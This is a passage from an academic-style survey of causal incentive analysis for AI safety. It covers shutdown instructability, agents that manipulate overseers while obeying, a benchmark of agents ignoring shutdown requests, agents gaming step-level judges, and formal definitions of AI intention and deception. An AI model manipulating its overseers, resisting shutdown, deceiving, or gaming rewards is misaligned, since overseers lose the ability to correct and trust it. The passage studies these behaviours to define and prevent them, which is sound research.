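Rewarding each step has its own risks. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), researchers trained video-editing agents with a reward for the final result combined with a judge's score for each step. After the 30th training update, the step scores kept rising while the results got worse. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before finishing the job, and it did worse than an agent trained on results alone on all but one type of task. The experiment shows how an agent can learn to please a judge one step at a time, although it did not test MONA, which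 would not have passed the final reward back to earlier steps. The researchers responded by phasing out the step scores between the 20th and 30th updates and training on results alone after that. A developer using MONA could not do the same without bringing back the incentive for multi-step hacks.

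## The case for it as a source of safety definitions

Changing a system's objective helps only if its developers are willing to train it on the new one. Researchers have also made a more modest case for causal incentive analysis, which is that its main product is a set of exact definitions. Good definitions would help even if nobody removed an incentive. Most people would agree that an AI system should shut down on request and should not deceive its users, but designers need to know what counts as deception or a proper shutdown to build such a system, as do evaluators to test it and lawyers to assign blame.

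Carey made safety definitions a goal of the thesis, hoping that incentive concepts could become specifications for designing AI systems and for analysing them legally or ethically. The precedent was fairness research, in which researchers first defined fair decisions in causal terms and then developed algorithms that satisfy those definitions.

### Shutdown

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for an AI system that lets people correct it. Such a system would help its programmers switch it off, would not manipulate or deceive them, and would build new agents only if people could switch those off too. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) turned the shutdown part of this informal list into a definition and proved what it guarantees.

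Their model, a shutdown game, is a causal influence diagram in which the agent makes two decisions. The agent acts first, and its action may affect what a human overseer sees or believes. The human then decides whether to request a shutdown, the agent decides how to respond, and the system either shuts down or keeps running. It counts as shut down only if any agents it has created have stopped too. The utility node at the end represents how well things turn out for the human, not the agent's objective.

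Let U be the human's utility under the agent's actual policy, and let U(off) be what it would be if the system shut down. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requests a shutdown, the system is certain to shut down.
- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever the expected value of U, given what the human can observe, is lower than that of U(off).
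- Caution: the expected value of U(off) is at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome.

The test of obedience is an intervention that makes the human request a shutdown, so the test covers requests the human would never actually make. Vigilance describes the human. A vigilant human always requests a shutdown when one is needed, but may also request unnecessary ones. The agent has to preserve this vigilance, for example by not hiding what the human needs to know.

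Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent does the human no harm on average, though the human can still end up worse off in a particular case. The proof sorts situations by what the human observes. When letting the agent continue would be worse than shutting it down, a vigilant human requests a shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets U(off). In every other situation, letting the agent continue is at least as good as shutting it down. Averaged over all situations, U is therefore at least as high as U(off), and caution ensures that U(off) is at least 0 on average.

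Carey and Everitt's example is a future chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, and ending it is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate users, they ask to stop exactly when stopping is better for them. If it does, they ask for whichever option is worse for them. Either way, the chatbot can then obey the request or do the opposite.

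| What the chatbot does | Condition it breaks | Users' average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves users alone, then obeys | none | ½ |
| Manipulates users, then obeys | vigilance | −½ |
| Leaves users alone, then does the opposite | obedience | −½ |
| Manipulates users, then does the opposite | obedience | ½ |

A chatbot manipulates its users and then obeys all their requests. Stopping it would harm nobody, but its users still lose ½ on average because the manipulation leads those who would be better off stopping to ask to continue.

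These chatbots all satisfy the caution condition. To see why the guarantee needs it, suppose an agent has made itself indispensable, so that the human loses 3 units of utility if it keeps running and 5 if it is shut down. A vigilant human would let it run, and the agent would obey any request it received, but the human would still lose 3 units.

The chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask is good for them on average, even though it breaks a condition. But this depends on the chatbot being right about what they want. If users instead care only about the chatbot doing as they ask, their average utility falls to −1. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent has both obedience and vigilance if and only if it never leaves the human worse off on average than a shutdown would, however the human's values and behaviour change, as long as the human stays vigilant.

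The definition also lets researchers compare designs. Utility indifference compensates an agent for the reward it loses when someone shuts it down, and causal indifference makes an agent plan as though it could not affect the shutdown request. Both remove the instrumental control incentive on the request. Carey and Everitt nevertheless construct a game in which both kinds of agent manipulate the overseer, because this raises their reward even if the request stays the same. The agents obey, but the overseer sometimes fails to request a shutdown when one is needed, and the average utility is −¼, which is worse than shutting down. Removing an agent's incentive to influence a request therefore doesn't ensure that the human makes the right one.

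#### Who keeps the human vigilant?

The main objection is that nobody knows how to ensure vigilance. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that maximises a reward subject to the three conditions, but it needs the human's true utility function to check vigilance and caution. If developers had that function, they could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown request. Carey and Everitt suggest several aids, such as AI advisers that debate a plan and tools that detect lying, but don't show that any would be enough. A year later, Carey wrote that the field still needed a theory of how to assure vigilance, and described the use of incentive concepts in safe design as only a partial success.

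Later theorists have made more progress on obedience. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that the causal approach assumes access to an explicit baseline for human utility. Nayebi's agent has five objectives in strict order of priority, with deferring to the human first and the ordinary task last. In a one-step game, this agent provably waits for the human's decision and tells the truth, but the proof that the human benefits assumes that the overseer is vigilant and that shutting down is safe. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also provides obedience, but whether the other two conditions hold depends on the goal the designer starts with.

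Other researchers prefer different definitions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls shutdown instructability stronger and more nuanced than its own definition, which allows an agent to resist for a while if it shuts down later. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from the work of Soares and the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley's agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but it doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. The 2026 paper drops the ban on causing the press, since people might want an agent to encourage a shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

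*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring obedience, though it doesn't use the causal definition. It inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents doing software work and gave each model a way to check that the request came from an authorised operator. It tested seven models on 150 tasks and recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for 63,000 tests in all. Depending on the source of the tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3%. In sessions recorded from real developers, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

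Because the researchers insert the request themselves, their test uses the same kind of intervention that defines obedience. That definition requires compliance with certainty, and none of the seven models complied every time. But Biyani and colleagues do not cite Carey and Everitt, and they don't test vigilance or caution. They acknowledge that an agent could get a perfect score by manipulating its operator into never requesting a shutdown. The chatbot that manipulates its users and then obeys them would also pass.

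### Intention

Shutdown instructability depends on an agent's behaviour and its consequences, so an evaluator can apply it without knowing what the agent was trying to do. Blame, manipulation and deception are harder to define without reference to intention. Machine learning researchers have often avoided the word "intention" or written that a system acts "as if" it had a purpose. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of intention meant to apply to AI systems.

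Under their definition, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one action over another. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were certain to burn anyway.

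Let a be the chosen action, b an alternative and o the outcome that a produces. The agent intends o if b, with o guaranteed, would have at least as much expected utility as a. When an agent acts for several reasons, Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, guaranteed together, would make b as good as a.

In the recommender example, polarising posts get 14 clicks. Suppose balanced posts were guaranteed to make users' opinions just as extreme. If balanced posts would then also get 14 clicks, the recommender intended to make opinions extreme. If they would get only 12, it did not intend this, because the effect on opinions was not a sufficient reason for choosing polarising posts. In both cases, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. Intention and instrumental control incentives share a graphical criterion, so the diagram can rule out an intention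 but can't establish one.

A lawyer would find Ward and colleagues' definition incomplete because it covers only outcomes that the agent wants, either for their own sake or as a means to something else. It leaves out side effects, even near-certain ones. For example, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it may not want the passengers to die. Hal Ashton's 2022 requirements for a definition of intent suited to algorithms would treat those deaths as indirectly intended.

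#### Testing for intention

An agent's intentions depend on its beliefs, and evaluators can't easily read an AI system's beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test. The evaluator observes the system's behaviour, changes the situation so that a particular outcome will happen regardless, and checks whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the evaluator treats the outcome as intended. The test draws on the same idea as the group's algorithm for discovering agents, which looks for systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects.

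Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with the original definition if the system would respond optimally to every such change and switches policy only when it gains by switching. Real systems only approximate these conditions, and measures of goal-directedness are one attempt to find out how closely.

They first applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

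Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical attention. In another conversation, the researchers told it to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

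In a third conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test has the strange implication that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the extra sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, so the change in behaviour did not reveal a clear intention. Individual conversations like these also illustrate the test without showing how often it gives the right answer.

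### Deception

Ward, Everitt and colleagues had already used intention to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition and test it on two small games. It requires a definition of belief, which also depends only on behaviour:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently on observing that it is false.
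- One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the deceiver does not believe it.

In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which it is and either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending, while an honest retreat would bring an attack and earn only 1.

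The weak signaller's behaviour meets the definition. The opponent does not attack, just as it wouldn't if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would prefer to retreat and get 3 points, so it defends with the intention of preventing an attack.

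Deception requires intention, so it requires a directed path from the deceiver's decision through the target's decision to the deceiver's utility. Sahbane and colleagues first removed that path with a path-specific objective, so that the signaller could not affect the opponent's decision during training. In the first game, the signaller learned to be honest. In the second, it saw a number that the opponent had to guess. It earned points for correct guesses but, in 10% of rounds, could earn more by causing a particular wrong guess. With the path removed, it learned nothing, because it could only score by influencing the opponent.

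They also tried a "shield", which rejects any new policy that meets the definition of deception. The shield produced the best honest policy in both games. This is the strongest evidence for the value of the definition itself. Honest reports and lies affect the opponent along the same path, so removing the path blocks both, but a designer can use the definition to block only the lies. Still, the games had only one step and an opponent with a fixed policy, and the shield tested every possible setting, which may be impractical for a realistic problem.

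The main objection is that evaluators must infer beliefs from behaviour. This has an odd consequence even in the first game, where the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak. By the behavioural definition, it therefore has no belief about its own strength, even though it can observe whether it is strong. It counts as a deceiver because it doesn't believe the statement, not because it knows the statement is false.

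Language models make the problem harder. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also treats a belief as something that helps to predict behaviour, but warns that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs. Models also tend to treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so an evaluator's prompt meant to reveal a belief may instead create one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging, concluding that attributing beliefs to language models can be a useful abstraction. However, its tests covered only one-off decisions, and it leaves other tasks to future work. It also points out that MASK, an evaluation of lying, assumes that researchers can elicit a model's beliefs.

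#### What recent deception research uses

Recent studies of deception have often used their own definitions. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gives models logic puzzles about whether a chain of links connects two points. It infers a deceptive intention from a consistent gap in performance between puzzles with a complete chain and equally long puzzles with a broken one. It infers deceptive behaviour when a model's answer to a hard question contradicts its later answer to an easier question about the same broken link. Neither measure applies the test from Ward and colleagues, which would guarantee an outcome and check whether the model still gives the false answer.

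*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) comes closer to the causal approach. It describes a hypothetical program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program says that it will trade and will not admit it, which looks like deception although nothing in the program favours misleading anyone. The program would also not count as deceptive under the definition from Ward and colleagues, because it would flip its coins in the same way whatever its listeners did.

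Shkolnikov proposes testing real models by comparing two kinds of false answer: denying a trade that took place, which protects the profit, and admitting to one that never happened, which gains nothing. If a model prefers only the profitable falsehood, that is some evidence that the benefit of misleading people affects its answers. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism it seemed to reveal. Other tests found that what the recipient knew could causally affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. Shkolnikov adds that even this would not show where the strategy came from, since a prompt or the training data could have supplied it. The 2023 definition doesn't cover the strategy's origin, which a court might need to know when deciding whether to blame the developer or the user.

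## The case that it is too coarse to assure safety

A precise definition of an incentive can still leave out much of what makes an agent dangerous. A causal influence diagram can show that an agent has nothing to gain by changing a variable, but the agent may still change it as a side effect. When the diagram does permit an incentive, it doesn't show how much the agent stands to gain. Critics raised both problems in 2021, and the method's developers have since accepted most of the criticism.

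### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, who had proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, invited questions on the AI Alignment Forum in April 2021. One reader asked about several theoretical research programmes, including causal incentives. Christiano (2021) warned in *AMA* that his answers were half-baked and that some concerned work he was unfamiliar with.

Christiano still thought developers would do well to apply this kind of analysis to the reinforcement learning systems they deploy, and that researchers in the field would benefit from thinking through such questions formally. He thought the work on incentives could make that easier, or make them more likely to reach correct conclusions. He doubted whether the framework could replace or complement other safety work.

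One concern was that most of the systems people want to deploy will ultimately have problematic control incentives. A test that nearly every useful system fails can't help developers decide which ones to deploy. For example, a coding assistant rewarded according to users' ratings can get a good rating only through what users think of its work. Its causal diagram therefore permits an incentive to influence their opinion, both when the assistant writes good code and when it hides its bugs.

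Developers would therefore need to know exactly what an agent's incentives are. They would also need to know how the agent responds to those incentives, since training may produce an agent that pursues something other than the objective it was trained on. Christiano was not sure that developers who knew all this would still need a more general framework.

Christiano also thought that the method would miss some important incentives. His example has one agent that predicts the world and another that chooses the actions with the best predicted results. A recommender could be split in this way into a predictor, which estimates how many clicks each kind of post will get, and a chooser, which shows the posts with the highest estimate. In this example, the predictor has learned from past data that polarising posts get 14 clicks and balanced ones get 10. The chooser's utility is the estimate, which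 the predictor computes before any user sees a post. Users' opinions therefore don't lie on the path from posts to utility, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. The chooser still picks polarising posts, because the estimate of 14 includes the clicks that come from changing people's opinions.

Overall, Christiano was somewhat more excited about another theoretical programme, Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory.

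### Carey's replies

Replying in the same thread, Carey agreed with Christiano on the facts but took a more favourable view of the method's potential. Carey also admitted that the group had not engaged much with safety problems over the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit into people's doctorates.

On the first objection, Carey strongly agreed that nobody could remove control incentives on every variable. The "more modest goal" was to prove, for particular variables such as a shutdown button or a person's values, either how to remove the incentives or why this is impossible under realistic assumptions. The group has partly met that goal. Path-specific objectives remove the instrumental control incentive on a variable the designer chooses, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA removes it for all later states and rewards. Carey also wanted to remove incentives for side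 effects, which neither result does. The shutdown button proved harder, because Carey and Everitt found that an agent with no incentive to influence the shutdown request could still manipulate the person who makes it.

Carey also agreed that researchers sometimes need more specific quantities. The group had privately discussed asking whether a particular action causes a particular outcome, which would be more relevant to safety than whether one variable affects another. The later definition of intention refers to particular outcomes, and so does the definition of obedience. The chatbots from the shutdown example show why the definition of obedience has to. A response incentive can't distinguish a chatbot that stops when users ask it to stop from one that does the opposite, because both are responding to the request.

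By 2024 Carey had drawn a lesson from such cases that is close to Christiano's second objection. In the thesis, Carey recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for applications. Carey's example is getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Response incentives could identify what would influence an optimal agent's decision, but to address the problem fully, researchers would also need to measure how much each factor matters and establish whether the system can explain itself at all.

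### Causal games

In the same thread, Everitt replied to the objection about the two agents. The group was working on incentives in diagrams with several agents, and Everitt was "pretty confident" that it would arrive at a good account.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) supplied the framework for such an account. A causal game is a causal influence diagram in which each decision and each utility belongs to one of several agents. The best policy for one agent can depend on the policies of the others, so an analyst usually looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Hammond and colleagues also add a node for each agent's decision rule and for every other variable's probabilities. Arrows between these extra nodes show what each agent must consider when choosing its rule. The researchers gave graphical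 criteria for finding these dependencies and proved them sound and complete for agents that respond optimally to one another.

The extra nodes let an analyst distinguish a change that agents know about before choosing their strategies from one that comes afterward. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with the British home insurance market, where firms attracted new customers with low prices and then charged them more at renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, proposed to ban firms from charging new and existing customers different prices. To model the ban, they remove the arrows from a customer's current insurer to two competing firms' prices, then let all the agents choose their strategies again. If the firms had already fixed their pricing strategies, the analyst would keep those strategies and trace only the direct effects of the change.

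The paper also shows how to express several existing concepts for analysing AI systems as causal games, but it leaves more substantive applications to later work. Other papers have used the framework, including *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) and *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025). The 2025 paper uses it to model an adversary as a strategic decision-maker instead of a matter of chance.

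This was only part of what Everitt had promised. In 2024 Carey still left a full analysis of incentives among several agents to future work, and explained that it could change the results in either direction. Treating part of the environment as a rational rival limits how that part can behave, which could rule out incentives that the single-agent criteria permit. But if a rival can observe an agent's policy and adapt to it, the two policies may influence each other along paths missing from the original graph, which could create incentives that the single-agent criteria had ruled out. For example, writers might notice which posts a recommender favours and produce more of them, but a diagram of a single recommendation would have no arrow for that influence.

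Modelling several agents does not resolve Christiano's example either. Carey's thesis includes a version, credited to Christiano, that uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If an analyst treats the whole program as the agent, it has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. If the analyst treats only the part that picks the action as the agent, the incentive disappears, although the program and its effects are the same. Carey notes that modelling the estimator as a second agent, with accuracy as its goal, would not change which variables meet the criterion. Whether the analysis finds an incentive therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the agent. Carey hopes that methods for discovering agents will make this choice less arbitrary, but warns that they too depend on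 modelling assumptions.

### Changing a variable without an incentive to

Carey and colleagues had proposed scoring a recommender on the clicks that users would have given if their opinions had not changed, an early form of path-specific objective. In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman made the related objection that such a recommender might keep changing users' opinions even though it had no incentive to control them.

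One small change to the recommender example produces this result. Suppose polarising posts get 12 clicks, instead of the earlier 8, from a user whose opinions stay moderate, because people find these posts more entertaining whatever their opinions.

| Posts | Ordinary score | Path-specific score, original example | Path-specific score, new example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Polarising | 14 | 8 | 12 |

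In the new example, the path-specific objective also favours polarising posts. The recommender shows them, users' opinions become extreme and the site gets 14 clicks. The designers have removed the incentive to change opinions, but this has made no difference to any user. The diagram of the new objective is the same whether the figure is 8 or 12, so the designers can't tell from it that this will happen.

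Armstrong and Gorman's own example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. If a newcomer loses to a stronger player who has an expensive weapon, the newcomer may overrate the weapon and buy it. To remove the incentive to exploit this, the designers score each match by what the newcomer would buy if their opinion of the weapons had not changed.

This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy one that is no better, since the newcomer learns the same skills from either opponent. But suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A newcomer who loses to it comes to overrate maces and also starts to learn how to use one. These two changes always occur together in the system's data, so the data can't show whether newcomers buy the mace because they overrate it or because they have learned how to use it. If the system attributes the purchases to skill, it will predict that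 newcomers would buy the mace even with their opinions held fixed, and it will keep matching them with opponents who carry one.

This is worse than an ordinary side effect. The mace sells because newcomers overrate it, but the system has found a proxy for their opinions that lets it behave as it did before. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would include no players who had learned to use the mace without coming to overrate it.

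#### The reply: stability

Farquhar and colleagues answered the objection in 2022 by arguing that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right way but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

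Computer security has a similar distinction. Making users type a project's name before they delete it prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. A secret password would help with both. Path-specific objectives suit variables that can withstand accidents but not attacks.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and others try to influence them from many directions. They acknowledge that this may not hold. The content that interests a user most might also radicalise them, as in the new recommender example. Their own simulated users were unstable too, and their preferences drifted faster because an accurate recommender kept showing them the same topics.

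A single example can show that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. Farquhar and colleagues call stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree", and add that several earlier safety proposals implicitly relied on the same condition. The reply therefore defends the method but gives up part of its appeal. The proof that an agent has no incentive still holds however capable the agent is, but concluding that the agent is safe also requires evidence about people, which the diagram can't supply.

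### Impact incentives

Carey told Christiano in 2021 that the group was starting to study "side-effect incentives". They appear in the 2024 thesis as impact incentives, which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether or not the agent benefits from it.

The definition compares the agent with a baseline policy, such as always showing balanced posts. Let W(π) be the value of a variable under policy π, and let W(π′) be its value under the baseline with the same random inputs. The analyst also chooses a way of measuring distance, δ, and a threshold, c. The variable has an impact incentive if, for every optimal policy π, there is some setting of the random inputs in which:

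δ(W(π), W(π′)) > c

In the new example, the only optimal policy under the path-specific objective is to show polarising posts. These posts make opinions extreme instead of moderate, so opinions have an impact incentive. In the original example, the same objective favours balanced posts, which are also the baseline, so there is no impact on opinions and no impact incentive.

The graphical criterion requires the decision to affect both the variable and some utility node, though not necessarily along the same path. If the decision can't affect the variable, the variable takes the same value under every policy. If the decision can't affect utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so optimality doesn't require any impact. When both paths exist, at least one model has the incentive. An example is a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, the variable and the utility each copy it,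 and the baseline always chooses 0. The best choice is then 1, which also changes the variable.

This criterion covers cases that the instrumental control incentive misses. For example, if polarising posts lead users to quarrel with their neighbours, the quarrels can have an impact incentive even though they don't affect clicks. The criterion also covers the chooser in Christiano's example, whose posts affect both the estimate and users' opinions.

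The drawback is that the criterion rules out very little. An agent's decision almost always affects its own utility, or there would be no reason to train it. When it does, the criterion permits an impact incentive on everything else the decision can affect. Christiano worried that too many useful systems would fail a test for control incentives, and even more would fail this one.

In 2021 Carey had not yet decided whether side-effect incentives should count as less dangerous than control incentives. In the thesis, the remedy depends on the designer's concern. If the concern is deliberate manipulation, a path-specific objective lets users discover new interests as long as the recommender gains nothing by steering them. If the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants to prevent any drift, a more suitable remedy is an impact measure, a penalty that grows as the variable moves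 away from its baseline. For instance, subtracting 5 clicks for each user whose opinions become extreme would cut the ordinary score for polarising posts from 14 to 9, below the 10 for balanced ones.

An impact measure creates a new instrumental control incentive because the recommender gains by keeping users' opinions near the baseline. Carey thinks this could be useful if political activists were flooding a site with extremist content and its owners wanted the recommender to suppress it. It would be troubling, though, if users were changing their minds for good reasons.

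### Presence and strength

Even where the concept fits the problem, a diagram shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. If polarising posts in the original example earned 10.01 clicks instead of 14, they would still be the best choice and the diagram would not change, but their advantage would fall from 4 clicks to 0.01. An advantage of 4 clicks gives the recommender a strong incentive to polarise its users, while training might never pick up an advantage of 0.01.

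The formal definition doesn't separate these cases either, since it requires only some difference in utility. Holding opinions moderate lowers clicks from 14 to 8 in one case and from 10.01 to 8 in the other, so the incentive is present in both. These drops of 6 and 2.01 clicks differ from the advantages of 4 and 0.01, so analysts would need to decide which they mean by the incentive's strength.

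Carey's concept of subtractive intent is a step towards a stricter test. Opinions pass this test if, without the recommender's influence on them, its chosen policy would do no better than the alternative. In the original example, polarising posts would get 8 clicks without that influence and balanced posts get 10, so the influence was decisive. If polarising posts would get 12 clicks without it, it was not. In this example, the path-specific objective depends on the same number. It changes the recommender's choice when the influence was decisive, and fails to when polarising posts would have got more clicks anyway. But subtractive intent still gives only a yes or no, and the answer is the same whether polarising posts would get 14 clicks without the influence or 10.01.

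This coarseness was deliberate. Everitt and colleagues wrote in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) that their theory sacrificed some detail for elegance by considering only the structure of an interaction, not its exact probabilities. This lets an analyst rule out an incentive without knowing any numerical values.

The graphical criterion is less useful when it doesn't rule an incentive out. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it. The answer might resemble a known result about d-separation, that variables are almost always correlated when the graph allows them to be. If so, nearly every incentive that a graph permits would exist to some degree, and a designer would learn little from an incentive's presence without knowing its size.

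### Cross-world queries

Some of these sizes are easy to measure. A company could show balanced posts to one random group of users and polarising posts to another, then compare their clicks. This would show whether the advantage is 4 clicks or 0.01, but not how much of it came from changing users' opinions.

To find out, the company would have to answer the cross-world query behind the figure of 8, which combines polarising posts with the opinions that balanced posts would have produced. No experiment can observe both in the same user. Carey and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that their control incentive amounts to a "natural indirect effect", a quantity statisticians use to study how a cause works through an intermediate step.

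Researchers can sometimes estimate such an effect when the agent acts only once. They can learn from one group what opinions balanced posts produce and from the other how clicks on polarising posts vary with opinions, then combine the two. This requires that some users stay moderate after seeing polarising posts and that no hidden factor, such as mood, affects both opinions and clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments are generally not enough once an agent acts over several steps. Suppose today's posts affect how often a user returns to the site, and each visit affects both clicks and opinions. The designers want to credit the recommender for clicks from extra visits, but not for clicks that come from changed opinions. They need to know how a user would behave if they made the extra visits but kept the opinions they would have had without them. An experimenter can't observe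 this combination, because they can't both increase a user's visits and leave them alone.

Impact incentives have the same difficulty. Suppose a randomised experiment finds that half of users have extreme opinions after seeing balanced posts, and half do after seeing polarising posts. The posts may affect nobody, so that the same people would be extreme in either case. Or they may affect everybody, so that each user would be extreme after one kind of post and moderate after the other. The experiment would give the same result under either explanation, but the impact on each user is zero under the first and as large as possible under the second.

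For impact measures, Carey suggests comparing the overall distribution of opinions under the two policies, which an experiment can measure. But in this example, the comparison would show no impact even if the posts had changed every user's mind.

Carey's 2024 thesis acknowledges that response incentives, instrumental control incentives and impact incentives all involve cross-world queries, which concern combinations of events that can never happen together. This matters little for ruling the incentives out, because the graphical criteria don't require computing these queries. It does matter for measuring how strong the incentives are. Carey treats this limitation as separate from the difficulty of knowing enough to apply the criteria. An AI system's own knowledge may not help with the measurement, because a capable agent has less reason to learn about impossible combinations of events than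 about what its actions would cause.

The problem has partial workarounds. In a simulation, experimenters can assume that the random inputs in different hypothetical worlds are independent. For real recommenders, Carey cites 2022 work by Micah Carroll and colleagues that identified assumptions under which a designer can infer users' hidden opinions from gradual changes in their behaviour, and then use those opinions to infer what users would otherwise have clicked. Carey concludes that measuring incentives with realistic data will require either independence assumptions of this sort or new definitions that are easier to test.

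## Whether the diagram requires knowing the answer in advance

An analyst needs a correct diagram to rule out an incentive, even though the analysis requires no numbers. The theorems hold only for the diagram the analyst has drawn, and they don't show that it matches a company's actual recommender. The method is therefore open to the charge of circularity, because an analyst who knows every channel through which a system could raise its score already knows most of what the analysis is supposed to reveal. If the analyst forgets a channel, the analysis will miss any incentive to use it.

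Deleting the opinions node from the recommender example shows how this happens. The only arrow left runs from posts to clicks, and it is accurate because posts do affect clicks. Balanced posts still get 10 clicks and polarising posts 14, and an analyst with those numbers would still correctly predict that the recommender will choose polarising posts. A randomised experiment would confirm both figures. But the criterion can now identify only a possible incentive to control clicks. It can't be applied to opinions because the diagram has no node for them.

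A missing arrow is easier to detect because it makes the diagram false. If the analyst had included opinions but left out the arrow from opinions to clicks, the analyst could not find the mistake from the logs. An experimenter could find it by keeping users' opinions moderate while showing them polarising posts, which would produce 8 clicks instead of 14. But the experimenter would have to think of opinions first to run that experiment.

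Everitt and colleagues argued that many of the arrows follow from design choices. That holds for what the recommender observes and what its objective rewards, but not for how users respond to it.

### What a designer has to know

Carey asks why only a handful of later projects have used incentive concepts in practical experiments, and suggests that one reason is the knowledge they demand. A designer doesn't always need a causal model of the system's whole environment. To give a recommender a path-specific objective, the designer needs one of two things:

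- the recommender's own causal model of how it manipulates users, so that training can make it ignore that effect
- knowledge of how users' preferences would develop naturally, so that training can make it cater to those preferences instead

When Carey was writing in 2024, most leading AI systems did not use causal models, and data about users could be expensive to obtain, so designers could rarely get either. Carey adds that the redesigned system might perform worse than the original. A company would therefore have to pay for the information before finding out how much the safer objective would reduce performance.

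This complaint is narrower than the charge of circularity. Carey's designer already suspects that the recommender manipulates opinions but lacks the data to do anything about it. A designer who has never thought about opinions wouldn't have that suspicion. Researchers have tried several ways to supply the missing knowledge, and most of them help Carey's designer more than the second one.

### Finding the arrows by experiment

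One way to justify a diagram is to derive it from experiments on the system. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) concede in *Discovering Agents* that modellers often just assume a causal model "without much justification". In a blog post about the work, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), they ask how anyone knows that a diagram accurately models a training setup. Their method finds the arrows and identifies which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

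"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change if the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, the probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left.

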